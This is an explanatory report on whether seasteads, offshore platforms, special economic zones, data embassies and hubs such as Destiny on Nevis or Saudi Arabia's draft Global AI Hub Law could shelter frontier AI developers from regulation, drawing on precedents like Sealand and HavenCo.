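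The difference is mainly in enforcement. Parties to the convention can take many of their disputes with each other to courts and tribunals, and can use a quick procedure to get some detained ships released. If the US Navy wrongly seized an AI platform flying the Marshall Islands' flag, the Marshall Islands could not use these procedures without American consent. It would have to rely mostly on diplomacy with a far more powerful country.

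Balloun (2012) argues in *The True Obstacle to the Autonomy of Seasteads* that seasteaders also need to take account of American criminal law, because the United States exercises such broad power at sea. One federal statute applies American law on crimes such as murder and assault to places outside every nation's jurisdiction, if the offender or victim is American. Those places would include a seastead that escaped the jurisdiction of every state. The statute does not regulate AI, but Congress could pass one that did.

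### The high seas biodiversity treaty

A newer agreement, the treaty on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction (often called the High Seas Treaty), makes it harder to set up a large platform on the high seas quietly. It took effect on 17 January 2026. Its duties on environmental assessment already apply, according to IUCN's *From Entry into Force to Early Implementation* (2026). The Environmental Law Institute's *Charting New Waters* (2026) reports that 86 countries had ratified the treaty by March. China, Brazil and Japan had joined by early 2026, while the United States had signed but not ratified, according to ESG Post's *Global high seas biodiversity treaty enters into force*.

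The duties fall on the state with "jurisdiction or control" over an activity, which for a floating data centre would normally include its flag state. Before authorising the platform, that state must screen the plan if the platform may have more than a minor or transitory effect on the marine environment, or if its effects are poorly understood. A large data centre that released heat into the open ocean would probably meet this test. If the screening gives reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution or significant harmful changes, the state must carry out a full assessment, consult the public and other states, and publish a report.

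If the flag state decides a full assessment is unnecessary, it must publish its reasons. Other parties then have 40 days to register their views, and the treaty's scientific body may make recommendations. After authorising a platform, the flag state must monitor its effects and review the decision if serious unforeseen harm appears.

The assessment would not serve as a licence for AI, because it concerns the marine environment. It would cover warm water and noise but not the risk that a model might help someone carry out a cyberattack. The company may keep proprietary information out of the published documents. Other governments would learn that the platform was coming and roughly where it would be, but they could not veto it. The treaty leaves the final decision to the state with jurisdiction or control, so a flag state that wanted the business could approve the platform despite any objections.

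## What became of the attempts to settle at sea?

Most people who have tried to settle at sea have stayed fairly close to a coast, so nobody has really tested the freedoms of the high seas. Some picked a spot just outside the nearest country's territorial sea and hoped its government would leave them alone. Others gave up on independence and asked a government for permission. Coastal states ended several attempts by force or in court, but others failed because they were too expensive or had too few customers.

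### The Seasteading Institute

Patri Friedman, a former Google engineer, and Wayne Gramlich wrote a book and a blog about seasteading, which came to the attention of people who knew the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Thiel agreed to fund an organisation, The Seasteading Institute, whose *The History of TSI* dates its founding to 15 April 2008. He began with $500,000, which the libertarian magazine Reason noted was the sum he had put into Facebook in 2004. By January 2017 he had given $1.7 million, according to *French Polynesia Agrees to “SeaSteading” Proposal to Build A Floating City* (Conan, 2017).

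Friedman argued in Cato Unbound (2009) that libertarians spent too much effort trying to change policy. He hoped that movable homes would instead put pressure on governments through competition. The journal's editors wondered whether even a credible threat to leave might do so. But the threat is credible only if ordinary people can afford to leave, so the theory depends heavily on the price of a floating home.

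Building for the open ocean is expensive because a platform has to survive storm waves, make its own power and water, and bring in everything else by ship. The Institute planned a prototype near San Francisco for 2010 but never built it. It then raised money from the public for a modular barge design by the Dutch firm DeltaSync and looked for a country to host it, as the design magazine Core77 reported.

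In sheltered coastal water, the waves are smaller, shops and hospitals are a short boat ride away, and a host government can give the settlement a recognised legal status. But the settlers also come fully under that government's control. The Seasteading Institute accepted this trade-off in French Polynesia.

### French Polynesia

The Seasteading Institute signed a memorandum of understanding with French Polynesia's government on 13 January 2017. It committed both sides to feasibility studies and to preparing a "special governing framework" for a floating island in a new special economic zone, according to Reason's *Seasteading in Paradise*. The Institute had to show that the project would help the local economy without harming the sea. Reuters reported that French Polynesia was interested partly because rising seas threaten its islands.

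A new company, Blue Frontiers, was to build the island. *Making Waves*, an article from the project managers' association PMI, gives the island's planned area as 7,500 square metres, with room for up to 300 residents by 2020. The boating site itBoat put the cost at $10 million to $50 million. With 300 residents, that is about $33,000 to $167,000 each for 25 square metres, including any shared space. The wide range suggests that nobody had yet priced a finished design.

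The island would have had little of the independence that seasteaders originally wanted. It was to float close to shore in French Polynesian territory. The Institute's director, Randolph Hencken, said in an interview reprinted in The National's *Real estate of the future?* that he did not expect it to be "terribly radical at first".

Local opposition grew during 2017. According to Reason, the ruling party declared early in 2018 that the memorandum had never committed it to allowing a seastead and had expired at the end of 2017. The Institute's side replied that it had finished the required studies, so there was nothing to renew. The disagreement made little practical difference, because the government had promised only to study the project, not to approve it.

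The Seasteading Institute blames the project's failure on a small minority who spread misinformation to discredit the president, Édouard Fritch, before an election. It says a crash in cryptocurrency prices also hurt the project, and that it returned the remaining funds. The election explains why the project was delayed better than why it ended, since Fritch won easily and could then have revived the plan but did not. Most likely, the island offered his government too little to be worth another argument with voters.

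The Seasteading Institute survived as an advocacy group. Others took up the work of building seasteads, including Ocean Builders, a company with backers who had made money in bitcoin.

### Phuket and Panama

Ocean Builders tried to settle off Thailand without asking anyone's permission. In early 2019 Chad Elwartowski, an American bitcoin investor, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, moved into a small cabin on top of a floating column off Phuket. They had placed it just beyond the 12-mile limit and believed it was in international waters.

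The Thai navy disagreed, and in April it accused the couple of threatening Thailand's sovereignty, an offence that can carry the death penalty. The couple fled before the navy arrived, and the navy towed the cabin ashore.

The criminal charge looks excessive for two people in a cabin, and Elwartowski denied that they had wanted to found a country. But Thailand had a good case for removing the structure. The cabin had no engine and stayed in one place, so it looked much more like an installation in Thailand's EEZ than a passing ship.

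The company moved to Panama and this time sought the government's cooperation. In late 2020 its founders bought a used cruise ship, the *Pacific Dawn*, for about $9.5 million and renamed it *Satoshi*, after the pseudonymous inventor of bitcoin. They planned to moor it in the Gulf of Panama and sell the cabins to people who worked in cryptocurrency.

Buying a used cruise ship is a cheap way to get hundreds of cabins, but the running costs are high. The owners needed fuel, a professional crew and safety certificates even if the ship never went anywhere. They gave up before any residents moved in. No government had to stop the project, because it was impossible without insurance and they could not find an insurer to cover the ship for its new use. There was nothing wrong with the ship itself, which later went back to ordinary cruising under another owner.

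Ocean Builders has since concentrated on the SeaPod, a house raised above the water on a column, off Panama's Caribbean coast. The first one tilted and partly flooded around its public launch in September 2022. In January 2025 Rüdiger Koch, one of the company's founders, finished 120 days in a capsule under a SeaPod, a record for living underwater. The SeaPods are in Panamanian waters under Panamanian law, so they have little to do with competition between governments.

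### Rose Island and the Minerva Reefs

Earlier founders had learned that coastal states do not tolerate new countries nearby. Giorgio Rosa, an Italian engineer, built a platform of 400 square metres about seven miles off Rimini, just outside the territorial sea Italy then claimed. In 1968 he declared it the Republic of Rose Island. Italian forces occupied it within weeks. Italy's highest administrative court upheld the order against it, and the navy blew it up in 1969.

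Rose Island had a bar, issued stamps and did no obvious harm to Italy. But the government suspected it was a way to avoid tax, and had no reason to wait to see what else its owner might do there. An American court had taken a similar view in 1965, when it barred a group from building a country called Atlantis, Isle of Gold on a reef off Florida.

The Minerva Reefs, in the South Pacific, were much farther from any government. Michael Oliver, a property developer from Nevada, led a group that brought in sand to raise part of the reefs above high tide and declared a republic there in January 1972. Tonga, whose main island is more than 400 kilometres away, claimed the reefs that June. Its king sent an expedition to raise the Tongan flag, and neighbouring states supported his claim. Tonga is one of the world's smallest countries, but the republic had no means of resisting it.

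### How Sealand lasted

Sealand is the main exception, since the same family has held it for most of the time since 1967. It is an anti-aircraft fort that Britain built in the Second World War and later abandoned, a platform on two concrete legs about seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former army major, ran an illegal radio station on another fort until a court fined him for it. He then moved to this one, drove off a rival station's crew with petrol bombs, and declared himself its prince in September 1967.

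According to Grimmelmann (2012), in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, the government offered Bates £5,000 to leave, and he asked for £90,000. Officials considered prosecuting him for keeping his 14-year-old son, Michael, out of school. In 1968 Michael fired a pistol across the bow of a ship working on a nearby buoy, and prosecutors charged father and son with firearms offences.

The judge threw out the case because the fort was outside the three-mile territorial sea. The judge also said that Parliament could make it a crime for a British subject to misuse a gun anywhere in the world, but had not done so in the Firearms Act. The ruling was therefore much narrower than the recognition of independence that Sealand's supporters often take it for. Ministers could have asked Parliament to close the gap in the Act, but in November 1968 they decided that Bates was doing no actual harm and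 that nothing justified using force or passing a special law.

A German court considered Sealand's statehood more directly. Alexander Achenbach, a German who had become a Sealand official, wanted to give up his German citizenship, arguing that he was now a citizen of Sealand. In May 1978 the administrative court in Cologne refused, holding that a man-made platform is not territory and that Sealand's supposed citizens did not live together as a community. That August a group linked to Achenbach seized the platform and locked Michael Bates up. His father retook it in a dawn helicopter raid and held one of the invaders for several weeks. Germany sent a diplomat to see the prisoner, and Sealand has cited the visit as recognition ever since.

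On 1 October 1987 Britain extended its territorial sea from three miles to twelve, which put Sealand inside it. Sealand replied that it was already a state and that the change did not affect it. Britain has claimed jurisdiction ever since but has never acted to enforce it. Britain still helped when a fire broke out on Sealand in 2006. A Royal Air Force helicopter took the only man on board to hospital, and the rescue services chose not to charge.

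Sealand therefore lasted mainly because it was harmless and because removing the family would have looked bad in the newspapers. A platform that worried the British government, such as the one HavenCo planned for Sealand, would have had no such protection.

### HavenCo

HavenCo, which rented out servers on Sealand from 2000, is the nearest precedent for using an enclave to shelter computing. Its founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, met at a cryptography conference on the Caribbean island of Anguilla in 1998. Both wanted to create a data haven, a place with fast computers and very permissive laws about what people may store on them. Anguilla was unsuitable because it banned gambling and pornography and its courts could shut a company down. Hastings learned of Sealand from a book on how to start a country.

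The Bates family liked the idea, and HavenCo launched with a cover story in Wired magazine. The company promised armed guards and several independent internet connections. Its server rooms would be filled with nitrogen, so anyone who entered would need breathing equipment. If an attacker got in anyway, staff could destroy the machines. HavenCo would refuse spammers, drug money and child pornography, but otherwise let customers do more or less as they liked. It projected that revenue would reach as much as $65 million by the end of the third year, and the founders hoped for a stock market value of $500 million.

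If Britain asserted its authority, HavenCo planned to fall back on accepting British law and becoming an ordinary British data centre. This plan may have reassured investors, but carrying it out would have removed any reason for customers to pay extra.

#### What was on the platform

Much of what is known about HavenCo's operations comes from *HavenCo* (Lackey, 2003), a talk Lackey gave at a hackers' conference after leaving the company. He had lost money and had reason to blame the Bates family, but much of his account is just as embarrassing for him, which makes it easier to believe.

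HavenCo's server rooms were never full, and they contained no nitrogen. The company kept reporters out of the south tower because there was almost nothing to see there. The cable connection to England arrived late, and then its provider went bankrupt, which cut HavenCo off for two months. HavenCo's satellite link carried 128 kilobits a second, about as much as a good home connection at the time. At that speed, one gigabyte takes more than 17 hours to send. Attackers sometimes knocked the company offline for days by flooding the connection with traffic.

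HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Its cheapest plan cost $750 a month, and Lackey estimated that the company charged ten times as much as comparable hosts on land. HavenCo told a reporter in 2002 that it was profitable, but it was only covering its day-to-day costs and had large debts coming due.

#### Why so few people wanted it

Grimmelmann explains the lack of demand using the example of the customer HavenCo most hoped for, a company that wants to keep its emails away from the courts. Suppose an American firm stores its emails on Sealand and a judge in New York orders it to produce them. The judge has no power over the server, but can send the firm's managers to prison for contempt if they are able to retrieve the emails and refuse. To be safe, the firm would also have to move its people, offices and bank accounts out of the judge's reach, and Sealand had no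 room for them.

To take payments from customers in a country, gambling sites usually had to set up a company there, and once they had, they tended to rent servers there too.

Other potential customers had cheaper options. Countries restrict different things, so a site that was illegal in France might be legal in the United States. The Tibetan government in exile, an early HavenCo client, ended up with a hosting company in Arkansas. Serious criminals could use stolen credit cards or hijack other people's computers. People who wanted to share music illegally did it from home and mostly didn't worry about being caught.

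#### How it ended

HavenCo had promised the Bates family a series of large payments, assuming it would soon be rich. The family agreed informally to wait, but by late 2001 relations were getting worse. An adviser to the family began to interfere in technical decisions and worried that HavenCo was bad for Sealand's image.

In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur, Alex Tan, proposed streaming films from Sealand. He would buy the DVDs legally and let one customer at a time watch each film. An American court had already ruled against a similar service for music, but Sealand could have written a law that allowed it. Data havens were meant for this sort of business. Sealand's ruling family refused because it feared that the United States would press Britain, which would then press Sealand.

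Lackey decided to leave, and that November he agreed to hand over control of the company in return for a restructuring of its debts. By his account, the family broke the agreement within days, kept his personal computers and never paid the $220,000 he was owed. Michael Bates disputes this and says he too put a great deal into HavenCo and got almost nothing back.

Lackey had no good place to take his complaint. Sealand's prince was also its highest judge, and winning a lawsuit in Britain would probably have established that Sealand was subject to British law, which would have destroyed whatever value HavenCo had left. The company carried on under the family's control with much stricter rules, including a ban on copyright infringement. Its website went offline in 2008.

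Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed from too little law rather than too much. It was beyond the reach of governments that might censor it, but it depended on a family that no court or parliament could restrain. This explains well how Lackey lost his company, but it explains less convincingly why the business failed, because the shortage of customers came first. If HavenCo had earned anything like the revenue it expected, it could have paid the family, who would then have had a strong reason to treat it well.

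Demand from AI developers might be stronger. HavenCo's customers could usually find a legal host elsewhere, but a developer whose project was illegal in every major country might pay ten times the usual price. Its managers and bank accounts would still be as exposed as those of the firm with the emails. Whoever controlled the platform could also refuse to host it, as the Bates family refused a film service before any government had complained.

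### Causes of failure compared

| Attempt | Legal position | Outcome | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis, Isle of Gold, 1965 | Reef on the American continental shelf | A court barred construction | Coastal state's opposition |
| Rose Island, 1968–69 | Fixed platform just outside Italy's territorial sea | Italy occupied it and blew it up | Coastal state's opposition |
| Minerva Reefs, 1972 | Artificial land on remote reefs | Tonga claimed the reefs | No means of defence and no allies |
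| HavenCo, 2000–08 | Tenant of an unrecognised state inside British territorial waters | The Bates family took control, and the service later closed | Too few customers, then a dispute with no neutral court |
| French Polynesia, 2017–18 | Planned zone in the host's own waters | The memorandum lapsed | Local opposition and little benefit to the host |
| Phuket, 2019 | Unauthorised structure in Thailand's EEZ | The navy removed it | Coastal state's opposition |
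| *Satoshi*, 2020 | Cruise ship meant for Panamanian waters | The owners gave up before anyone moved in | Insurance and running costs |
| SeaPods, from 2022 | Houses under Panamanian law | A few prototypes | No legal independence, and early engineering trouble |

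## Which new enclaves are planned, and do any change the rules for AI?

Since about 2020, most people planning new enclaves have looked for land in a willing host state rather than a site on the open sea. None of the projects described below exempts frontier AI developers from safety rules. They mainly offer land, electricity, lower taxes, quicker permits or, in a few cases, the protection of foreign law.

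An exemption from AI law would often be worth little, because a zone can only exempt a company from laws that exist, and most of the likely host countries have no statute on frontier AI. An AI company would gain more from a guarantee that any AI statute the host passes later won't apply in the zone. In its stability agreement, Próspera's developer sought this kind of protection against new laws in general. No newer project seems to advertise such a guarantee for AI.

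| Project | Promoter | Legal basis | Stage | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itana, Nigeria | Private company | Existing free zone law | Early development | Taxes and customs |
| AI Growth Zones, Britain | UK government | Planning and energy policy | Several sites named | Permits and power |
| US–UAE campus, Abu Dhabi | Both governments and the company G42 | Agreement between governments | Construction began in 2025 | Access to chips, land and power |
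| Destiny, Nevis | Olivier Janssens' companies | 2025 zone law and an unsigned agreement | Before the Nevis legislature | Taxes and civil law |
| Ciudad Blanca Tech Park, Honduras | New Land LLC | None announced | Advertising | Unclear |
| Praxis | Private company | None | Search for a site | Unclear |
| Freedom cities, United States | Lobby groups and think tanks | Draft bill | Proposal | Federal environmental, tax and labour rules |
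| Global AI Hub Law, Saudi Arabia | Saudi regulator | Draft law | Proposal | Which country's law covers hosted data |
| AI data rules, Dubai | The DIFC | Zone regulation | In force | Adds duties for some AI systems |

### Taxes, permits and power

Itana is a district for technology companies in the Lekki Free Zone, east of Lagos. Its founders include the Nigerian entrepreneur Iyinoluwa Aboyeji, and one of its backers is Pronomos Capital, a fund Patri Friedman started to invest in new cities. Nigeria already exempted companies in its free zones from most taxes and customs duties, so Itana didn't need a new law. This probably spared it much of the opposition that Próspera met. But Nigeria can change the terms for all its zones at once, and a 2025 tax law narrowed the exemption for zone companies that sell to customers in Nigeria.

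Britain's AI Growth Zones have no separate law. The government announced them in January 2025 and chose Culham, near Oxford, as the first site. By the end of the year it had named others in north-east England and Wales. Developers get help with planning permission and a faster connection to the electricity grid, which a large data centre may otherwise wait years for. Objections have mostly been about electricity, water and the landscape.

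In October 2025 the British government separately proposed an AI Growth Lab, where regulators would temporarily relax particular rules so that companies could test AI products under supervision. This would change the rules for AI in approved trials rather than in a particular place. The proposal responded to regulation that slows the use of AI in fields such as health care, and had little to do with training frontier models.

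The biggest of these projects is the campus in Abu Dhabi that the United States and the UAE announced in May 2025. It would cover ten square miles (26 square kilometres) and have five gigawatts of capacity. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it, and American companies are to run much of the computing. The first 200 megawatts, for a group of companies that includes OpenAI, were due in 2026.

The campus needs American chips, which require US export licences, and the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States. American critics still worried that China might get hold of the chips or use them remotely. A developer there would have plenty of electricity, but both governments would watch it closely.

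### Destiny on Nevis

The private project closest to a decision is Destiny, planned for Nevis, the smaller island of the Caribbean federation of St Kitts and Nevis. Its promoter is Olivier Janssens, a Belgian who made his fortune in bitcoin. The zone would be tax-free, with its own security and a "Code of Destiny" for civil matters and criminal procedures, according to ABC News' *Tiny Caribbean island turns to Bitcoin tycoon to help save its economy* (2026). On its website, the company promises a "Monaco-Dubai" of the Caribbean (McFall, *Billionaire wants to transform Alexander Hamilton's birth island*, 2026).

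The zone would cover up to 2,670 acres (10.8 square kilometres), which is nearly 12 per cent of Nevis but only about 4 per cent of the whole federation of St Kitts and Nevis. Press reports wrongly give the 12 per cent figure as a share of the country. According to Inquisitr's *Nevis leaders weigh $1 billion tax-free zone deal with Destiny* (2026), the zone would start as a much smaller parcel. At full size, it would be more than twice as large as Próspera.

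#### The zone law

The legal basis is Saint Christopher and Nevis' *Special Sustainability Zones Authorisation Act, 2025*, which the federal parliament passed in August 2025. It allows the prime minister to sign an agreement with a developer if the cabinet and the Nevis administration approve.

A zone on Nevis would have two kinds of rules. "Zone laws" take effect only after both the federal National Assembly and the Nevis Island Assembly pass them. "Zone bylaws" need no such vote once the agreement is in force, and whoever governs the zone can amend them. The developer's independence therefore depends heavily on how much the agreement leaves to bylaws.

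The state keeps foreign affairs, defence, citizenship and residence, national and island elections, the constitutional jurisdiction of the higher courts, and any power that the constitution does not allow it to transfer. The list omits criminal law, which host countries elsewhere nearly always keep, but the constitution probably prevents the state from transferring much of it.

The agreement may also settle which existing laws apply in the zone, and the Act counts treaties among those laws. Excluding a treaty would be of limited use to a developer, because St Kitts and Nevis would still owe its treaty duties to other countries despite its agreement with Janssens.

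The premier of Nevis may revoke a zone if the developer misses its deadlines. The Act also has no safeguard like the two-thirds majority that Honduras required for changes to its ZEDE law, so a later parliament could presumably repeal it by an ordinary vote. A developer would then have to rely on the agreement, which must provide for investment protection and dispute settlement, and might end up with a claim for money, like Próspera's investors.

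The Act contains no rules on AI and no exemption for it. The two legislatures could include an exemption in a zone law, but Janssens' companies have mainly advertised a resort, and say they have letters of intent with four five-star hotels. A large data centre would also fit poorly with the Act, which requires a developer to plan for "comfort, luxury and sustainability" and aim to get at least 70 per cent of the zone's energy from renewable sources.

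#### What Nevis would get

The government wants the project because it is losing one of its main sources of income. St Kitts and Nevis has sold citizenship to investors since 1984, and the programme brought in about $2.5 billion over more than a decade. At one point it made up more than a quarter of the economy. The country is now winding the programme down under pressure from the European Union. Mark Brantley, the premier of Nevis, told the Associated Press that the money would be hard to replace quickly.

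This history should worry anyone who hopes that a small state would shelter an AI project against the wishes of larger ones. The European Union had no authority over the country's citizenship law, but it could make travel to Europe harder for the country's citizens, and that was enough to threaten an industry the government depended on.

Under the draft agreement, as ABC News describes it, Janssens' companies would have to:

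- invest $250 million in the first five and a half years;
- pay the Nevis administration $50 million by 2031, with the first $10 million going to the island's hospital;
- give 10 per cent of net profits to the Nevis government, another 10 per cent to a jointly managed fund and 5 per cent directly to Nevisians;
- pay the government $10,000 for every new home sold;
- provide $1 million a year for scholarships abroad.

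Janssens also says he plans to give every Nevisian $100 a month until the project makes a profit. Nevis has about 12,000 residents, so that would cost roughly $14 million a year.

These terms address one complaint about Próspera, whose neighbours had no formal share in its success, and would give Nevisians a reason to want the zone to last. But a share of net profits pays nothing until there are profits, and a developer has some freedom in how it calculates them. The two sides had not yet decided who would manage the joint fund or how the direct payments would work.

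#### The dispute

Opponents fear land seizures, environmental damage and what some call a "neocolonial system". They complain that parliament passed the 2025 Act without public hearings. Some Nevisians say they have received offers for property that isn't for sale and could not get Land Registry documents for land they live on. Brantley replies that parliament handled the Act like any other bill, that his government has sold no land to the developers, and that all sales will be private and voluntary.

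The federal government also objected to parts of the plan. The Nevis administration sent it the application in January 2026, and in July Prime Minister Terrance Drew identified four issues that he said fell under federal authority. SKNIS's *Federal Statement on Proposed Destiny Project* (2026), a government press release, lists customs, law enforcement, the courts, treaties and financial regulation among the matters in which the federation has a role. Drew said no agreement would displace the constitution.

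By 26 November the developers and both governments had agreed on a text but had not signed it. SKNVibes' *Nevis moves closer to Destiny project as agreement heads to public consultation* (2026) reports that the Nevis Island Assembly would hold a first reading of the enabling law on 30 November, then adjourn for public comment. *Nevis weighs $1bn private enclave with own legal system* (Fox, 2026) reports that the legislature had begun considering the plan by 2 December. Brantley has put all 222 pages of the agreement online. This is much more openness than the villagers of Crawfish Rock got, though it came after parliament had created the legal framework.

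### Projects without a legal basis

Promoters are still proposing new enclaves in Honduras. New Land LLC, an American company, advertised Ciudad Blanca Tech Park as a "smart city" in Brus Laguna, in the remote Mosquitia region, using videos of skyscrapers and offering a form of residence tied to investment. Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026), which draws on an investigation by the Honduran outlet Contra Corriente, reports that the company promised a special regime and an autonomous business zone. With the ZEDE regime annulled, it is hard to see what law could provide that autonomy.

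The region also contains a UNESCO World Heritage reserve and large areas that Miskito, Pech and Tawahka communities own collectively. Many residents said nobody had consulted them. The president of one Indigenous council defended the project as economic development and denied that it was a ZEDE. Part of the project's website disappeared after the criticism. In July 2026, Ciudad Blanca existed mainly as advertising.

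Praxis has raised far more money, but it too has no host state that has given it a separate legal system. Dryden Brown and Charlie Callinan founded it in 2019 to recruit a community first and find territory later. In October 2024 the company announced financing of up to $525 million, most of it conditional on progress. Brown had visited Greenland that year hoping to buy land or even independence, and in 2025 Praxis promoted a site near a space force base in California. Until a host state grants it a legal system, nobody can say what rules an AI company would face there. Praxis's own preferences are a poor guide, because the host would bargain over them.

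### Freedom cities in the United States

The American campaign is unusual because it would put enclaves in the country where many frontier developers already work. In 2023 Donald Trump, then a candidate, proposed a contest to create as many as ten new "freedom cities" on federal land. In March 2025 WIRED reported that several groups, one of them with ties to Próspera, were meeting officials in his administration and preparing legislation.

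Supporters disagree about how far the idea should go. The American Enterprise Institute's *Freedom Cities* (2025) presents the cities mainly as an answer to the housing shortage, with private developers building new municipalities over 5 to 25 years. Lutter (2025), in *Freedom Cities*, focuses more on industry. He wants to waive or streamline federal environmental reviews, speed up permits and offer tax incentives, which he says would benefit housing, biotechnology, aeronautics and energy.

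A draft Freedom Cities Act goes further. According to Dwell's *“Freedom Cities” Won’t Solve the Housing Crisis*, developers would apply to a board with members from the departments of commerce, the treasury and the interior. The board could "waive, modify, or adjust the enforcement" of federal regulations in the new cities. It could do this for Environmental Protection Agency and Internal Revenue Service rules, and for the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal law on wages and hours. Residents could not vote in state elections.

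Dwell does not list AI safety rules among its laws, but promoters want to attract data centres, among other industries, and a general power to waive federal regulations could presumably cover a future AI regulation. The bill is therefore the closest thing to an AI exemption among the private proposals. However, three government departments would decide whether to grant it, and they could refuse a developer they considered dangerous.

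A federal enclave might also protect a developer from state law. When a state gives the federal government jurisdiction over land, laws the state passes afterwards generally do not apply there unless Congress allows it. A company there might escape a later state law on how it trains its models, but probably not one on the products it sells to the state's residents.

Critics object mostly to the power the cities would give their owners. They also point to the lack of water on much federal land, and to the risk experimental nuclear reactors could pose to people outside the cities. The bill's prospects worsened in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. The administration can still sell or lease some federal land under existing law, but only Congress can exempt the cities from the wage and hour law.

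### How a data embassy works

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where a state keeps its own data on another state's soil under special legal protection. Estonia and Luxembourg set up the first. After cyberattacks in 2007 knocked out banks, newspapers and government websites, Estonia wanted copies of its most important records in a safe place abroad. According to e-Estonia (2020), it chose ten datasets, including the population, land and business registries.

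Estonia and Luxembourg signed a treaty in June 2017 to protect the servers. Estonia negotiated it because it was unclear whether the Vienna Convention, the 1961 treaty on diplomatic relations, would protect them in an ordinary embassy. An Estonian adviser says in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that the country did not want to be the first to test this in court.

The treaty affects the building, the data and the staff in different ways:

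- **The building** remains on Luxembourg's territory, in a data centre that Luxembourg's government owns. Under the agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia, Luxembourg provides working premises, charges for the lease and gives Estonia's representative access. The premises are inviolable. Euronews (2019) reports that no Luxembourg official, including a judge or a police officer, may enter without Estonia's approval.
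- **The data** stay under Estonian control. Luxembourg's authorities may not read them without Estonia's approval, even with an order from one of their own courts.
- **The staff** are a different matter, because inviolable premises do not make the people inside them immune. A technician in Luxembourg is normally subject to Luxembourg law, unless a treaty or diplomatic status gives that person immunity. The question hardly arises in practice, since the data embassy is little more than a room full of servers.

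An Estonian official overstated the site's status by telling Euronews that it is "our territory, our jurisdiction", since even a conventional embassy is not foreign territory. The host country's law still applies in an embassy, but its officials can't come in to enforce it.

That protection binds only Luxembourg, and no treaty on inviolability would have stopped the drones that hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, during the war with Iran. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* also points out that Estonia's project relied on private suppliers such as Microsoft and Dell, so its independence was partly nominal. The law scholar Rachovitsa is more favourable, arguing in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026) that a state can exercise digital sovereignty effectively outside its own territory. Both views seem partly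 right, since a treaty can keep out the host's police but the state still has to get its hardware from somewhere else.

Bahrain passed a law in 2018 to attract foreign data, and in 2021 Monaco followed Estonia in arranging to keep state records in Luxembourg. Neither gives a private AI developer a refuge. Luxembourg made its promises to other states, about those states' own records. A company would need a government to sponsor it, and that government's law would then cover its data.

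### Saudi Arabia's draft law

Saudi Arabia has proposed opening the model to companies. In April 2025, its communications regulator, CST (2025), began a month-long consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law. The draft is not a law on AI safety. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *KSA*, it mentions AI specifically only in its title and refers more broadly to "advanced technologies" in the text.

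The draft law provides for three kinds of hub, each a data centre or a clearly marked part of one. The table combines two law firms' accounts, Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* and Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025).

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A foreign government | An operator working under an agreement with a foreign government | Customers of an approved service provider |
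| Law for the data | The foreign government's | The foreign government's | That of a country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |
| Building | Immunities that a treaty sets | As for a private hub, unless the parties agree otherwise | Saudi law |
| Staff | Immunities that a treaty sets | As for a private hub, but Saudi law normally applies to the operator outside the hub | Saudi law |

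If a French AI company rented chips in a virtual hub and chose French law, French courts and authorities would have exclusive jurisdiction over its customer content. The draft defines customer content to include software and data, so it would probably cover the company's models. French law includes the European Union's AI Act, so the company's home regulation would still apply. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons sees this as an attraction of the scheme, because European companies could use Saudi data centres without leaving the European legal system.

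A company could try to avoid the AI Act by incorporating its customer entity in a country with no AI law and choosing that country instead. The draft does not obviously prevent this, but the AI Act would still apply to any model the company offered in Europe. Saudi authorities could also step in if they reasonably considered that the hosting might be a harmful act against the kingdom or any other state. Hosting a model that helped attackers shut down a foreign power grid would easily meet that test.

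Saudi authorities may also enter a private hub in an emergency. The Council of Ministers could end any arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the other country broke down. Customers of a virtual hub would then normally have 120 days to move out, while a treaty would set the period for the other kinds of hub. An AI company could copy its models to another country well within 120 days, but replacing thousands of chips in that time would be much harder.

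A foreign government would benefit most from the law. If it trained its own frontier model in a private hub, it could negotiate immunity for the staff, the building and the technology, and its own law would apply. The model's safety would then depend almost entirely on that government.

The draft had not become law when the law firm CMS last reviewed it for *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and Internet Policy Review still called it a draft in August 2026. Meanwhile, Saudi Arabia has issued a national framework for managing AI risks, which Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) describes as a guide for government and private bodies. So the country currently has few binding rules on frontier AI that a hub could offer an escape from.

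### Dubai's rules for AI

The DIFC already has rules for AI that are stricter than its earlier general data law. In September 2023 it added Regulation 10 to its data protection rules, which covers AI and other autonomous systems that process personal data. A company that uses such a system must tell people about it, explain what the system does with their data and be able to show that the system meets standards of fairness, security and accountability. Commercial use in high-risk cases requires certification and an officer responsible for the system.

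A bank that used AI to decide who gets a loan would have to consider these duties, and so might a laboratory training a frontier model on data that included personal information. The regulation protects people's data but does not require anyone to test whether a model could help build a weapon or act against its developer's wishes.

The DIFC had practical reasons to add rules rather than remove them. It modelled its data law largely on Europe's, and its banks and law firms need to exchange data with clients and offices in countries that expect similar protection. A zone that competes for such firms gains little from a reputation for lax AI rules, though that reputation would do less harm to a zone with no established business, such as Praxis if it finds a host.

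## Could an enclave physically house a frontier AI project?

Even a zone that promised never to regulate AI would be of little use to a developer that couldn't run its chips there. Training a frontier model can take as much electricity as a large city uses, and islands such as Roatán and Nevis don't have nearly that much to spare. Other parts of an AI project need very little power, and a company can register in one country, employ researchers in another and rent chips in a third.

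### What each part needs

The figures below are rough, and some of them come from calculations later in the section.

| Part | Chips | Power, including cooling | Outside network link | People on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering the company | None | None | Email | None |
| Research | Laptops, if the large chips are elsewhere | An office's worth | Ordinary broadband | About 200 to several thousand |
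| Training a frontier model | 100,000 to more than a million | 140 megawatts (MW) to more than 1,000 MW | Modest | Perhaps a few hundred technicians |
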